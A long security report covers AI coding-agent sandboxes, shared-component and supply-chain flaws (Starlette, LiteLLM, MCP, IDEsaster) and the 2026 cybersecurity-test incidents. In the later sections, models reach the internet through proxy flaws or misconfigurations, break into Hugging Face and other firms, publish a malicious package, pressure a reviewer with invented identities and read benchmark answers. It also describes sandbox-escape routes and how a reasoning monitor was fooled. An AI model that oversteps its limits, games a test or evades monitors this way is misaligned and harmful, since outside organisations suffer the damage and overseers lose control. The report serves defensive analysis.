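Command filters and approval requests both depend on a description of an action before it happens, and that description may be incomplete or wrong. With a sandbox, no one has to predict what a command will do, because the operating system blocks forbidden access when the command attempts it, regardless of how an attacker worded the command or who approved it.

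The measures in the table combine recommendations from Eykholt and colleagues with protections that address the other failures above.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An account with few rights, with limits on files and programs that the operating system enforces | Access to the rest of the machine | Damage to the files that the task needs |
| A short list of permitted network destinations | Remote control and theft through other addresses | Theft through a permitted site, as happened with Copilot |
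| A fresh environment for each task, with no secrets in it | Leaks between customers and the theft of stored credentials | Misuse of the access that the task requires |
| Read-only settings and instruction files | Changes by the agent to its own restrictions | Harmful code elsewhere in the project |
| Checks on the agent's files before other programs use them | Attacks that start after the files leave the sandbox | Harmful code that the checks miss |

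The last two measures matter because an attack can succeed without breaking the sandbox. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) got past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. The hostile code that Liu and colleagues got into a project's files would spread in the same way. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google downgraded the two findings about its products, while other makers issued patches.

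Coding agents still vary widely in how much isolation they provide. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven systems as of July 2026. Codex had the most thorough sandbox and kept some sensitive folders read-only even in projects the agent could edit. Claude Code offered a sandbox that users had to switch on. Opencode relied on permission rules, and Mistral Vibe had no sandbox.

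Isolation also takes work to maintain. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. This helps explain why users of OpenHands and SWE-agent turn their containers off. A container also gives little protection if it holds the user's keys and only copy of the project.

A sandbox can make a user's approval more useful by letting the agent ask for it less often. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans, so people seem to exercise judgement when questions are less frequent and easier to understand. An agent could run routine commands freely inside its sandbox and ask only before it publishes code or changes something outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this works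 only if the sandbox is configured correctly, and that many developers lack the expertise to do this. Eykholt and colleagues therefore want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a few lines of code.

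## Flaws in shared components and copied code

The ready-made sandboxes that Eykholt and colleagues want would protect many agents, but a defect in one of them would expose every agent that used it. Agents already share much other software, and several defects in that software became public in 2025 and 2026.

### How one defect reaches many agents

Few companies write all of an agent's code themselves. Their developers download packages of ready-made software from public registries such as PyPI, the main registry for Python. Each package lists any other packages it needs, and the installer fetches those too. A team building a tool server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may therefore install a web framework that nobody on the team chose.

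Agents share other layers too. A model gateway passes requests to models from several companies and usually holds the keys for all of them. Coding agents often run inside an editor that another company wrote. Developers can also share a service, such as a contractor that tests their models.

### Following the Starlette fix

Starlette, a Python framework for handling web requests, has 325 million downloads a week, according to InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026). FastAPI (another popular framework), vLLM (a program for running language models), LiteLLM (a model gateway), and most MCP servers depend on it.

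An expert at the security company X41 D-Sec found the flaw, CVE-2026-48710, during an audit of vLLM. OSTIF, which managed the audit, explains the cause in *BADHOST* (2026). Starlette sent each request to the correct part of a program, but it rebuilt the address it reported to other code partly from a field that the visitor controls. A program that used the reported address to decide who had to log in could check the rules for one page and then serve another.

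The researchers said in InfoQ that the web server, Starlette and the login check each behaved correctly in isolation. As a result, nobody was clearly responsible for fixing the flaw. OSTIF credits Starlette's maintainer with taking on the job of patching the shared code, because otherwise thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves.

The patch then had to travel through several other parties, as Anyscale's *Security Advisory* (2026) shows. Anyscale hosts AI applications for other companies.

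1. Starlette's maintainer released the corrected version, 1.0.1, on 21 May 2026, a day before the flaw became public.
2. Products whose version of FastAPI ruled out Starlette 1.0.1 had to upgrade FastAPI as well. Some releases of LiteLLM were in this position, according to Corgea, a security company.
3. Many applications start from a base image, a bundle of software that a supplier maintains. Anyscale announced on 28 May that its next base images would include the correction.
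4. Each customer had to rebuild its own application with the new version.
5. Each customer had to deploy the result. Until then, Anyscale's service would keep starting new copies of the old version whenever the application got busy.

OSTIF published further details because companies were slow to update and researchers kept finding vulnerable services online. On 2 September, more than three months after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

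The official severity score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as moderate, may explain part of the delay. The people who found the flaw considered it critical because of its effect on other products, and InfoQ quotes a commenter who blamed the moderate rating for poor patch rates. Red Hat defends the rating in *CVE-2026-48710*, arguing that the flaw gives an attacker nothing by itself and matters only if an application uses the rebuilt address to control access.

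vLLM did use it that way, so outsiders could send requests to a model without the required key. That problem has its own number, CVE-2026-48746, and a score of 9.1, according to Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.22.0. Both scores are defensible because one describes a library and the other a product, but a company that looked only at the library's score could easily have put off an urgent update.

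vLLM's developers could also have prevented the problem without any change to Starlette, by checking the address as it arrived. OSTIF recommends this to every project and expects the same kind of bug to recur. The case is mainly a shared-component vulnerability, since one change to Starlette removed it, but the habit of trusting a rebuilt address is a weakness that can turn up in products that never used Starlette.

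### What a component inventory leaves out

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in a product and their versions. A company with a good inventory can find out in minutes which of its products contain Starlette.

The list has to describe the software that actually runs. OSTIF warns that AI tools often bundle their own copy of Starlette, so a search of the packages installed on the host machine can miss it. Companies also have to search inside the images they deploy.

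Even an accurate inventory isn't enough to tell which products are exposed. Red Hat found Starlette in five of its products and rated the impact low for all of them. Red Hat Satellite's services don't use path-based login checks and sit behind proxies. OpenShift Lightspeed checks users' identities by another method. The other three either don't use Starlette to answer requests or cannot reach the faulty code. Someone had to examine each product to find this out, which takes far longer than searching a list.

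Inventories also normally omit code that a programmer pasted from another project, and they may not record a package that an automated build downloaded and then deleted. The second omission mattered in March 2026, when a dangerous version of a popular package was available for only a few hours.

### The compromised LiteLLM packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, containing code that stole passwords, keys and cloud credentials. They had not altered the project's source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they appear to have bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly.

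*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the theft of the publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated release process used Trivy without specifying a version, and all its steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived publishing credentials, which a compromised copy of Trivy could read. *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March, five days earlier.

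LiteLLM was therefore compromised through a shared component before it put its own users at risk. Its developers had also made a mistake much like that of the makers of the coding agents on GitHub, who left credentials where a process that didn't need them could read them.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, so its figures are probably the most reliable. A company that installed LiteLLM at noon would be safe under the shorter estimates but exposed under PyPI's. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed it before 16:00 UTC to check.

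Automated systems often install the same package many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims. FutureSearch found that version 1.82.8 ran its hostile code during installation, while 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. People noticed the attack because a bug in 1.82.8 overloaded the machines it ran on.

Many of the people at risk had not chosen LiteLLM but used packages that depend on it. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 2,054 of these (88%) had version rules that allowed one of the hostile versions. The count doesn't show how many installations took place, and it leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

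Removing the two versions from PyPI stopped new infections, but the attackers could keep using the credentials they had already stolen, so each victim had to replace every credential on the machine. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, after rebuilding its release process to run different steps in separate environments.

LiteLLM's official container image pins its package versions, which protected its users from a malicious release. Two months later, pinned versions kept some LiteLLM users from simply installing the Starlette fix. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically, which spreads fixes and malicious releases equally quickly.

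PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases, so that researchers have time to spot malicious ones. But a company that waited three days would have stayed exposed to the Starlette flaw for two days after it became public. PyPI therefore advises exempting security updates from the wait, as two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do by default. The exemption works only if someone has identified the release as a genuine security fix.

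### A disputed design in the Model Context Protocol

In April 2026, the company OX Security reported what it called a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The disputed behavior is in MCP's STDIO mode, where a program starts a tool on the same computer by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with the tool. If a product lets an outsider choose that command, the outsider can run other software on the machine.

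OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the remote code execution vulnerability in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol as the result of an architectural decision, not an ordinary coding error, and says it affects software with over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that the behaviour is present in the official software kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX's researchers ran commands on six companies' live services, made more than 30 reports to affected projects and obtained 10 CVE numbers.

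Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". By OX's account, Anthropic regards STDIO as a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into it. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is Anthropic's only word on record. The best technical argument for Anthropic's position, also from VentureBeat, is that filtering the commands would either break this way of starting tools or move the problem elsewhere. The IBM testers' results support this, since several permitted commands could start other programs.

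OX's larger numbers measure how widely people use MCP, not how many products let outsiders choose a command. A server is not exposed in this way if only its owner controls the settings. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also considers the finding narrower than its headline.

Developers can use MCP securely, so the CVE Program's rule for protocols assigns the vulnerabilities to the products that use it insecurely. Replacing MCP would not fix a product that lets strangers choose which program it starts. By both standards, OX found a weakness that recurs across products, rather than a flaw in the protocol they share. This reading also fits an earlier CVE assigned to OpenAI's Codex CLI, which ran the commands listed in a project's MCP settings without asking the user.

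OX's case is stronger as an argument about defaults. It objects that the developers of 200,000 servers will not all check their inputs correctly. History supports this objection, since SQL injection became rare only after defaults improved. The official kits could, for example, require developers to list the tools a product may start. This would stop them from accepting arbitrary commands by accident, though it wouldn't make every product safe.

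Attackers could combine the Starlette flaw with a separate vulnerability in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271, which let a logged-in user run commands through LiteLLM's page for testing MCP tools. The Starlette flaw could get them past the login, and Corgea reports that CISA warned of attackers using the two together. A company that had tolerated the LiteLLM vulnerability because it required a login would have had to reassess the risk.

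### ShadowMQ and the copied files

Copied code can spread a flaw between products that share no package. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a series of vulnerabilities that the security company Oligo found in inference servers, the programs that run AI models and answer requests to them. These servers are one layer below an agent, but an attacker who controls a server can reach the prompts and data of every agent that uses it.

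The servers received messages over a network without checking who sent them, and unpacked the messages with pickle, a Python tool for storing data. Pickle can run code while unpacking, so it is safe only for data from a trusted source. Oligo first found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in other servers.

| Project | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safer format | October 2024 |
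| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that messages come from a trusted sender | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with a different safer format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete as of November 2025 | – |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None as of November 2025 | – |

The affected file in SGLang begins with a comment that it is "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is good for these three projects, but Lumelsky doesn't give a similar history for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM. The developers of those two projects may have made the mistake separately, because pyzmq, the messaging library that the projects used, has a convenient function that unpacks messages with pickle. ShadowMQ may therefore include some recurring weaknesses as well as copied ones.

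The library's maintainers could not repair the copies for everyone, because the function is useful between trusted machines. They added explicit warnings about untrusted data, according to BeyondMachines, but each project still had to change its own code. Other projects could not easily have reused vLLM's repair, because it replaced a whole engine, which is a much larger job than correcting a file.

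A software inventory would have been little help, because it would list pyzmq for all of these projects, and for many others that use the library safely, but would omit the file that SGLang copied from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of network connections of this type open to the internet, but these do not necessarily belong to vulnerable servers, because the messaging system has many other uses.

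### IDEsaster and the editors beneath coding agents

The shared element is harder to identify in IDEsaster, researcher Ari Marzouk's name for more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools. Marzouk found them over six months and disclosed them in December 2025, and 24 have CVE numbers. The affected tools included GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Cline, Roo Code, Windsurf, Zed, Junie and Kiro. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that several general attack methods worked on every tool tested.

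In each attack, injected text made the agent follow the attacker's instructions, the agent changed a file without asking the user, and an ordinary editor feature then caused the harm. Editors have long had features that contact a web address or start a program because a project file refers to it.

The tools inherited these features. Cursor and Windsurf are modified versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and Copilot, Cline and Roo Code are add-ons for it. Junie works in JetBrains editors, and Zed is its own editor. The tools therefore depended on at least three separately built editors, and switching between them would not have removed the problem.

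Each vendor chose on its own to let its agent edit project files without asking. Two of the three groups of attacks that The Hacker News describes depended on this setting, which was on by default. The project files included the editor's settings, so an agent could change what the editor would do next.

According to Marzouk, vendors left the editor out of their security analysis because its features had been there for years. Those features were reasonable while only the user could change the settings, just as Hardy's compiler was correct until the staff gave it permission to write to the company's directory. The vendors changed who could write to the settings files without re-examining the code that reads them.

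The responses were also separate. For one of the methods, Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed each received a CVE number, while Anthropic added a security warning to Claude Code. A change to Visual Studio Code, such as asking the user before a new setting takes effect, could protect several products. However, the makers of modified versions would have to adopt the change, and it would not protect Junie or Zed.

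IDEsaster is therefore best described as a recurring weakness in the agents' harnesses, which the inherited features made much more harmful. Vendors made the mistake independently fewer times than there are vulnerabilities, because Roo Code began as a copy of Cline and Marzouk counted each method of attack separately, so some products appear several times.

### One origin and many patches

The table compares kinds of shared flaw with recurring weaknesses. A compromised package has its own column because updating it cannot undo a theft that has already happened.

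| | Defect in a shared component | Compromised package | Copied code | Recurring weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it? | The maintainer, then each product that takes the update | The registry removes the package, and each victim replaces its credentials | Each project with a copy | Each maker |
| Is one patch enough? | Yes, once every product has installed it | No | No, though one project's patch may fit another | No |
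| How quickly can a company determine its exposure? | Minutes to find the component, longer to see whether the product uses the faulty part | Quickly if it has records of what it installed and when | Slowly, unless the copy names its source | Slowly, by examining the design and testing it |
| How many systems can fail at once? | Every exposed product that uses the faulty part | Everyone who installs or runs the bad version | Several, if the copies are still similar | Usually fewer, since an attack may need changes for each product |
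| Can it return in a new product? | Yes, if the product includes an old version | Yes, if an attacker compromises another release | Yes, if someone copies from an unrepaired project | Yes, whenever a team repeats the mistake |

When copied code first spreads, a flaw in it resembles a flaw in a shared component. It has one origin, the affected files may be nearly identical, and an attack on one project is a good guide to attacking the others. Once someone finds the flaw, it is more like a recurring weakness, because each project has to correct its own copy. SGLang doesn't receive vLLM's corrections automatically, and vLLM's maintainers may not know who has copied their files. One project's patch also becomes less likely to fit another as the copies develop separately.

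Recording where copied code came from can make flaws in it much easier to repair. Oligo knew where to look because of the comment at the top of SGLang's file, and a project that keeps such comments can periodically check the original for security fixes. Without them, engineers can search for distinctive lines of code, but this stops working once someone has rewritten the file.

AI coding tools may make the origin of copied code harder to trace. Lumelsky warns that these tools tend to repeat common examples, including vulnerable ones. A company that uses code written this way has no original project to monitor for fixes.

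## The test-environment incidents of summer 2026

Competing companies can share a supplier as well as code. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of security tests, and a testing company reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had done the same. Three of the developers had used test environments from one contractor, Irregular, so the incidents at first seemed to come from a single defect.

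These incidents happened during tests of how well models can break into computers, and no attacker caused them. The tests were often capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a simulated network. Testers usually switched off the filters that block such work in ordinary products, so safety depended heavily on the environment around the model.

| Models | Who ran the environment | Intended boundary | What failed | Who was affected |
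|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No internet, apart from software packages fetched through a proxy | The proxy had previously unknown flaws | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
| Four Claude models, an OpenAI model and a Meta model | Irregular | No internet | A misconfiguration left the internet reachable | Several outside organisations |
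| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Attacks only on the simulated network | AISI allowed internet access without restricting its use | GitHub users and open-source maintainers, with no confirmed harm |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | No outside help with the tasks | A list of permitted sites included GitHub | Nobody outside, but the test result was invalid |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software only through a proxy, a program that fetched packages for them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy to reach the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

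According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, agents in separate runs began leaving each other notes on the proxy in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the proxy this way, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The proxy failed under load in early July, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt proxy the next day.

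Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI discovered its involvement on 20 July, while investigating a different alert.

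The rebuild makes it hard to blame one software flaw. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about but still let the agents use a complicated service that could itself reach the internet, so the agents only needed to find another flaw. Outside experts told Axios that incidents like this were preventable (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*). OpenAI could not have patched a flaw that nobody knew about, but it could have stopped the tests in June.

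### What the Irregular cases have in common

The developers' statements support the attribution to Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the evaluation partner in all three incidents. In a statement on 4 August about outside tests, OpenAI (2026) also named Irregular and added that the contractor had reported related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular accepts the link. It told The Record that the three companies had encountered "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether other clients had too (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were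 more*).

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how much the cases have in common. In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, co-founder Omer Nevo gives Irregular's account, which traces the incidents to a single scenario about a malicious employee at a made-up company whose name turned out to match a real internet domain. In a tiny fraction of runs, models from several developers went to the real domain and broke in. This account fits OpenAI's description of its case and the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

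It does not fit the other two incidents Anthropic described in July. Anthropic wrote that each of the three involved a different scenario. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. In the other, a research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one of them.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if Irregular made two mistakes. It left the internet reachable, which affected every case, and it chose a domain name that belonged to someone else, which affected only some. Closing the connection alone would have prevented all the incidents. The number of victims is uncertain because disclosures from different developers may describe the same company.

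Anthropic calls the cause both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Calcalist reports that Irregular sometimes leaves internet access on deliberately to make its tests realistic, so the two companies may have had different expectations of this environment. Even if the setting is corrected, the misunderstanding can recur with the next test unless both companies agree on what the environment allows and someone checks it.

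Meta has disclosed the least. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed this, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Little about the case is well established beyond the attribution to Irregular.

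### AISI and Kimi K3

AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its incident report describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

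No agent escaped AISI's sandbox or tried to. The institute had told the agents which simulated systems they could attack but not what they were forbidden to do on the internet. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Those 10 runs are 8% of the total, compared with the 6 in 141,006 that Anthropic first reported. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic searched many kinds of test, most of which probably had no internet access, while every agent in AISI's exercise had it. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public.

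The Kimi K3 case was much milder. Frontier Security, an American testing company, ran Moonshot's model on benchmark software from AISI. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier had expected the environment to prevent outside access, but the model found that it could reach GitHub, where it downloaded the benchmark and read the answers. ComplexDiscovery reports that Frontier clarified on 8 August that the environment had blocked most of the web. GitHub was on a list of sites permitted for maintaining software packages. The answers were public, so the model did not break into anything.

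### One cause or several

ComplexDiscovery argues that the controls failed in different ways, so it is a mistake to read these disclosures as one repeated failure. The three tests of transfer mostly support this view, except in the Irregular cases.

| Environment | Would one patch fix every affected system? | Would the flaw remain if someone replaced the shared part? | Would the same route work unchanged elsewhere? |
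|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's | Yes, for all the developers that used it | No, unless the new supplier made the same mistake | Models from several developers used it in this environment |
| OpenAI's | A patch from the proxy's maker fixes one flaw for all its customers | That flaw would go, but the risky arrangement would remain | Perhaps, where others run the same unpatched proxy in a similar way |
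| AISI's | No, AISI has to change its own rules and network | Yes, a different simulated network would not limit internet use | Yes, wherever agents have open internet access |
| Frontier's | No, unless others copied the same list | Yes, as long as the list stayed the same | Yes, wherever agents can reach GitHub and the answers are there |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta shared Irregular's environment, so a single mistake could affect all three, and their disclosures should count as one failure of isolation. That leaves four environments that failed, each in a different way. Even these failures may not be fully independent. If the list of permitted sites came with AISI's software, other users of that software could have copied the same gap.

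Some weaknesses did recur in a more general form. OpenAI and Frontier each allowed a service for a harmless purpose, and agents used it for something else. GitHub's Copilot agent had the same problem when stolen credentials were sent out through a site that its firewall had to allow. This mistake is specific enough to look for in other systems, although the fix differs each time.

Another common factor was tasks that the agents could not solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its test had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes on the proxy. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules. Two of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July began when Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target. AISI cautions that hard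 tasks do not fully explain the incidents, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

### How far the models were responsible

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic thought they had attacked real systems because they believed this.

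Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a later assessment, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

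The assessment also raised the number of incidents from three to four. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts for an outside review in August. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. All four incidents, covering seven runs, took place in exercises that the same partner had built.

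The open connection therefore exposed a weakness in the models themselves. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in both Irregular's environment and AISI's, so the behaviour was not limited to one contractor's set-up. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

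OpenAI similarly found that its research model had sometimes been rewarded in training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the model's training runs. The two developers' models share no known components, so the tendency to pursue a task past its limits looks like a recurring weakness. Most of the evidence still comes from models instructed to attack something.

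### Lessons for other organisations

The repairs specific to Irregular and the proxy do not help an organisation that used neither, and it may have no list of its own like the list of sites that Frontier needs to narrow. The rates of misbehaviour do not carry over either. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and harness of its public products, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A company that uses a commercial agent for office work should expect far less of this behaviour than the testers saw, though OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

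The need to check a boundary from the inside applies more widely. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had confirmed this. Before a test, an engineer can try to reach the outside world from the machine the agent will use, and can repeat the check after any change. The engineer should also check where each permitted service can connect, since an agent with no direct connection may still be able to reach the internet through one of those services. Organisations that invent target companies for exercises also need to check that the names are not taken, and to check again later because someone may register them.

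Agents also need explicit limits and a way to stop. Anthropic did not tell its models which systems were in scope, and it thinks that doing so clearly would probably have kept them off the internet. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic reran parts of its transcript with clues that it had no authorisation. Agents still need to be isolated, because a model may misread instructions or find reasons to disregard them.

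Monitoring has to lead to action while the agent is still running. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so testers cannot rely on victims to alert them.

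Since then, OpenAI has expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It believes the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But one kind of monitor that Anthropic tried on the old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. An organisation that relies on a model's explanations should therefore also monitor the agent's network traffic, which shows where the agent connected even if the model was mistaken about its environment.

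## Reporting a weakness that many vendors have

Irregular knew which clients had used its faulty test environment, but someone who finds a recurring weakness has no list of the vendors affected. The weakness may affect dozens of products, most of which haven't been tested for it, and each maker has to find and repair its own version.

The usual way of reporting software flaws suits a flaw that one maker can fix. A researcher tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and a public notice lists the unsafe versions, normally with a CVE number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. This works reasonably well for a shared component, because companies can search their inventories for its name. But a weakness that recurs across separately built agents doesn't appear in anyone's inventory, and it may have no complete fix.

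### What the recipient of a warning needs

A company responding to the Starlette flaw needed the component's name, the affected versions and the fixed version number. It then had to work out whether its own products were exposed. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, launched on 1 April 2026, that explores how CVE records could help with this second step.

The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) record covers the download-counter flaw that Elad Meged found in Claude Code. It lists the affected versions, from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163, and explains that the product had approved a whole website in advance, including pages an attacker could control. Companies that use Claude Code can check their version and update, but a company that makes a competing agent will probably get no alert, because Claude Code is not one of its components. Even if its engineers read the record,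 they still have to recognise the same design in their own product and test their own list of approved sites.

These engineers need a description of the pattern and a safe way to check for it. For the mistake that Copilot, Gemini CLI and Claude Code Action shared, the description could be one sentence: the harness hides credentials from the commands it runs but leaves them in another process that the agent can read. An engineer could make an isolated copy of the system, replace the real key with a worthless marker, and use each tool directly to see whether it can reach the marker. This check needs no attack text, and because it doesn't involve the model, the result shouldn't change between runs.

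Weaknesses in the model are harder to check for safely, because someone has to run actual attacks.

| | Shared-component vulnerability | Recurring weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | A named component and its affected versions | A combination of design choices |
| How to check | Search the inventory, then see whether the product uses the faulty part | Examine the design and run a harmless test |
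| What to do | Install the corrected version | Choose a repair that suits the product, knowing what it leaves open |
| Who should get the report | The maintainer, then everyone who uses the component | Makers of similar products, including products nobody has tested |
| How to confirm the repair | Check the version | Repeat the test, and run it again when the design changes |

### Why some coding-agent flaws got CVE numbers

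Anthropic, Google and GitHub assigned no CVE numbers and published no advisories for the flaws Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Vulnerability scanners, which compare installed software with the CVE catalogue, therefore could not warn people still using older versions. Anthropic had received Guan's report in October 2025 and responded by updating the security advice in its documentation.

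Meged's findings, presented in August, fared better. Underhill (2026) notes in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Anthropic issued several patches before the last of the Claude Code flaws got a number. A flaw in Gemini CLI also has a number. The table combines both sets of findings.

| Finding | CVE number | Severity (out of 10) | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
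| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | None reported | 9.4 | Blocked one command and advised users to restrict the tool |
| Gemini CLI Action (Guan) | None reported | – | Added warnings to the prompt |
| Copilot agent (Guan) | None reported | – | Called it a known limitation, then looked for ways to restrict access |
| Claude Code's approved website (Meged) | CVE-2026-54316, published 23 June | 6.0 | Fixed it in version 2.1.163 |
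| Gemini CLI in unattended jobs (Meged and Dan Lisichkin) | CVE-2026-12537, published 24 June | 10.0 | Fixed it in version 0.39.1 |
| Codex workflow (Meged) | None reported | – | Separated the two runs and documented the instruction file as untrusted |

The contrast between April and August is therefore partly due to when the findings happened to become public. Both CVE numbers date from June, and one of the August findings apparently has none. The Gemini CLI flaw also went without a number for two months. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to 24 April and lists no CVE.

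Neither severity nor a lack of authority to assign CVE numbers explains which flaws got them. The Claude flaw with the higher severity score has no number. Anthropic gained authority to assign numbers for its own products only on 28 July, according to Callahan at the news site Forkast, but GitHub had already assigned the June number for Claude Code. Google assigned the Gemini number itself, and MITRE can assign one when a supplier has no authority of its own or after a valid dispute over a decision.

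The form of a CVE record probably explains more. A record has to identify a product and its affected versions, and both numbered flaws were fixed in a corrected release. Guan's attacks used text that the agents were supposed to read, and the makers' responses reduced the risk without removing it. GitHub runs the Copilot agent itself, so its customers had no version to update. The Next Web doesn't report the companies' own reasons, but it describes prompt injection as a grey zone between code faults and model behaviour.

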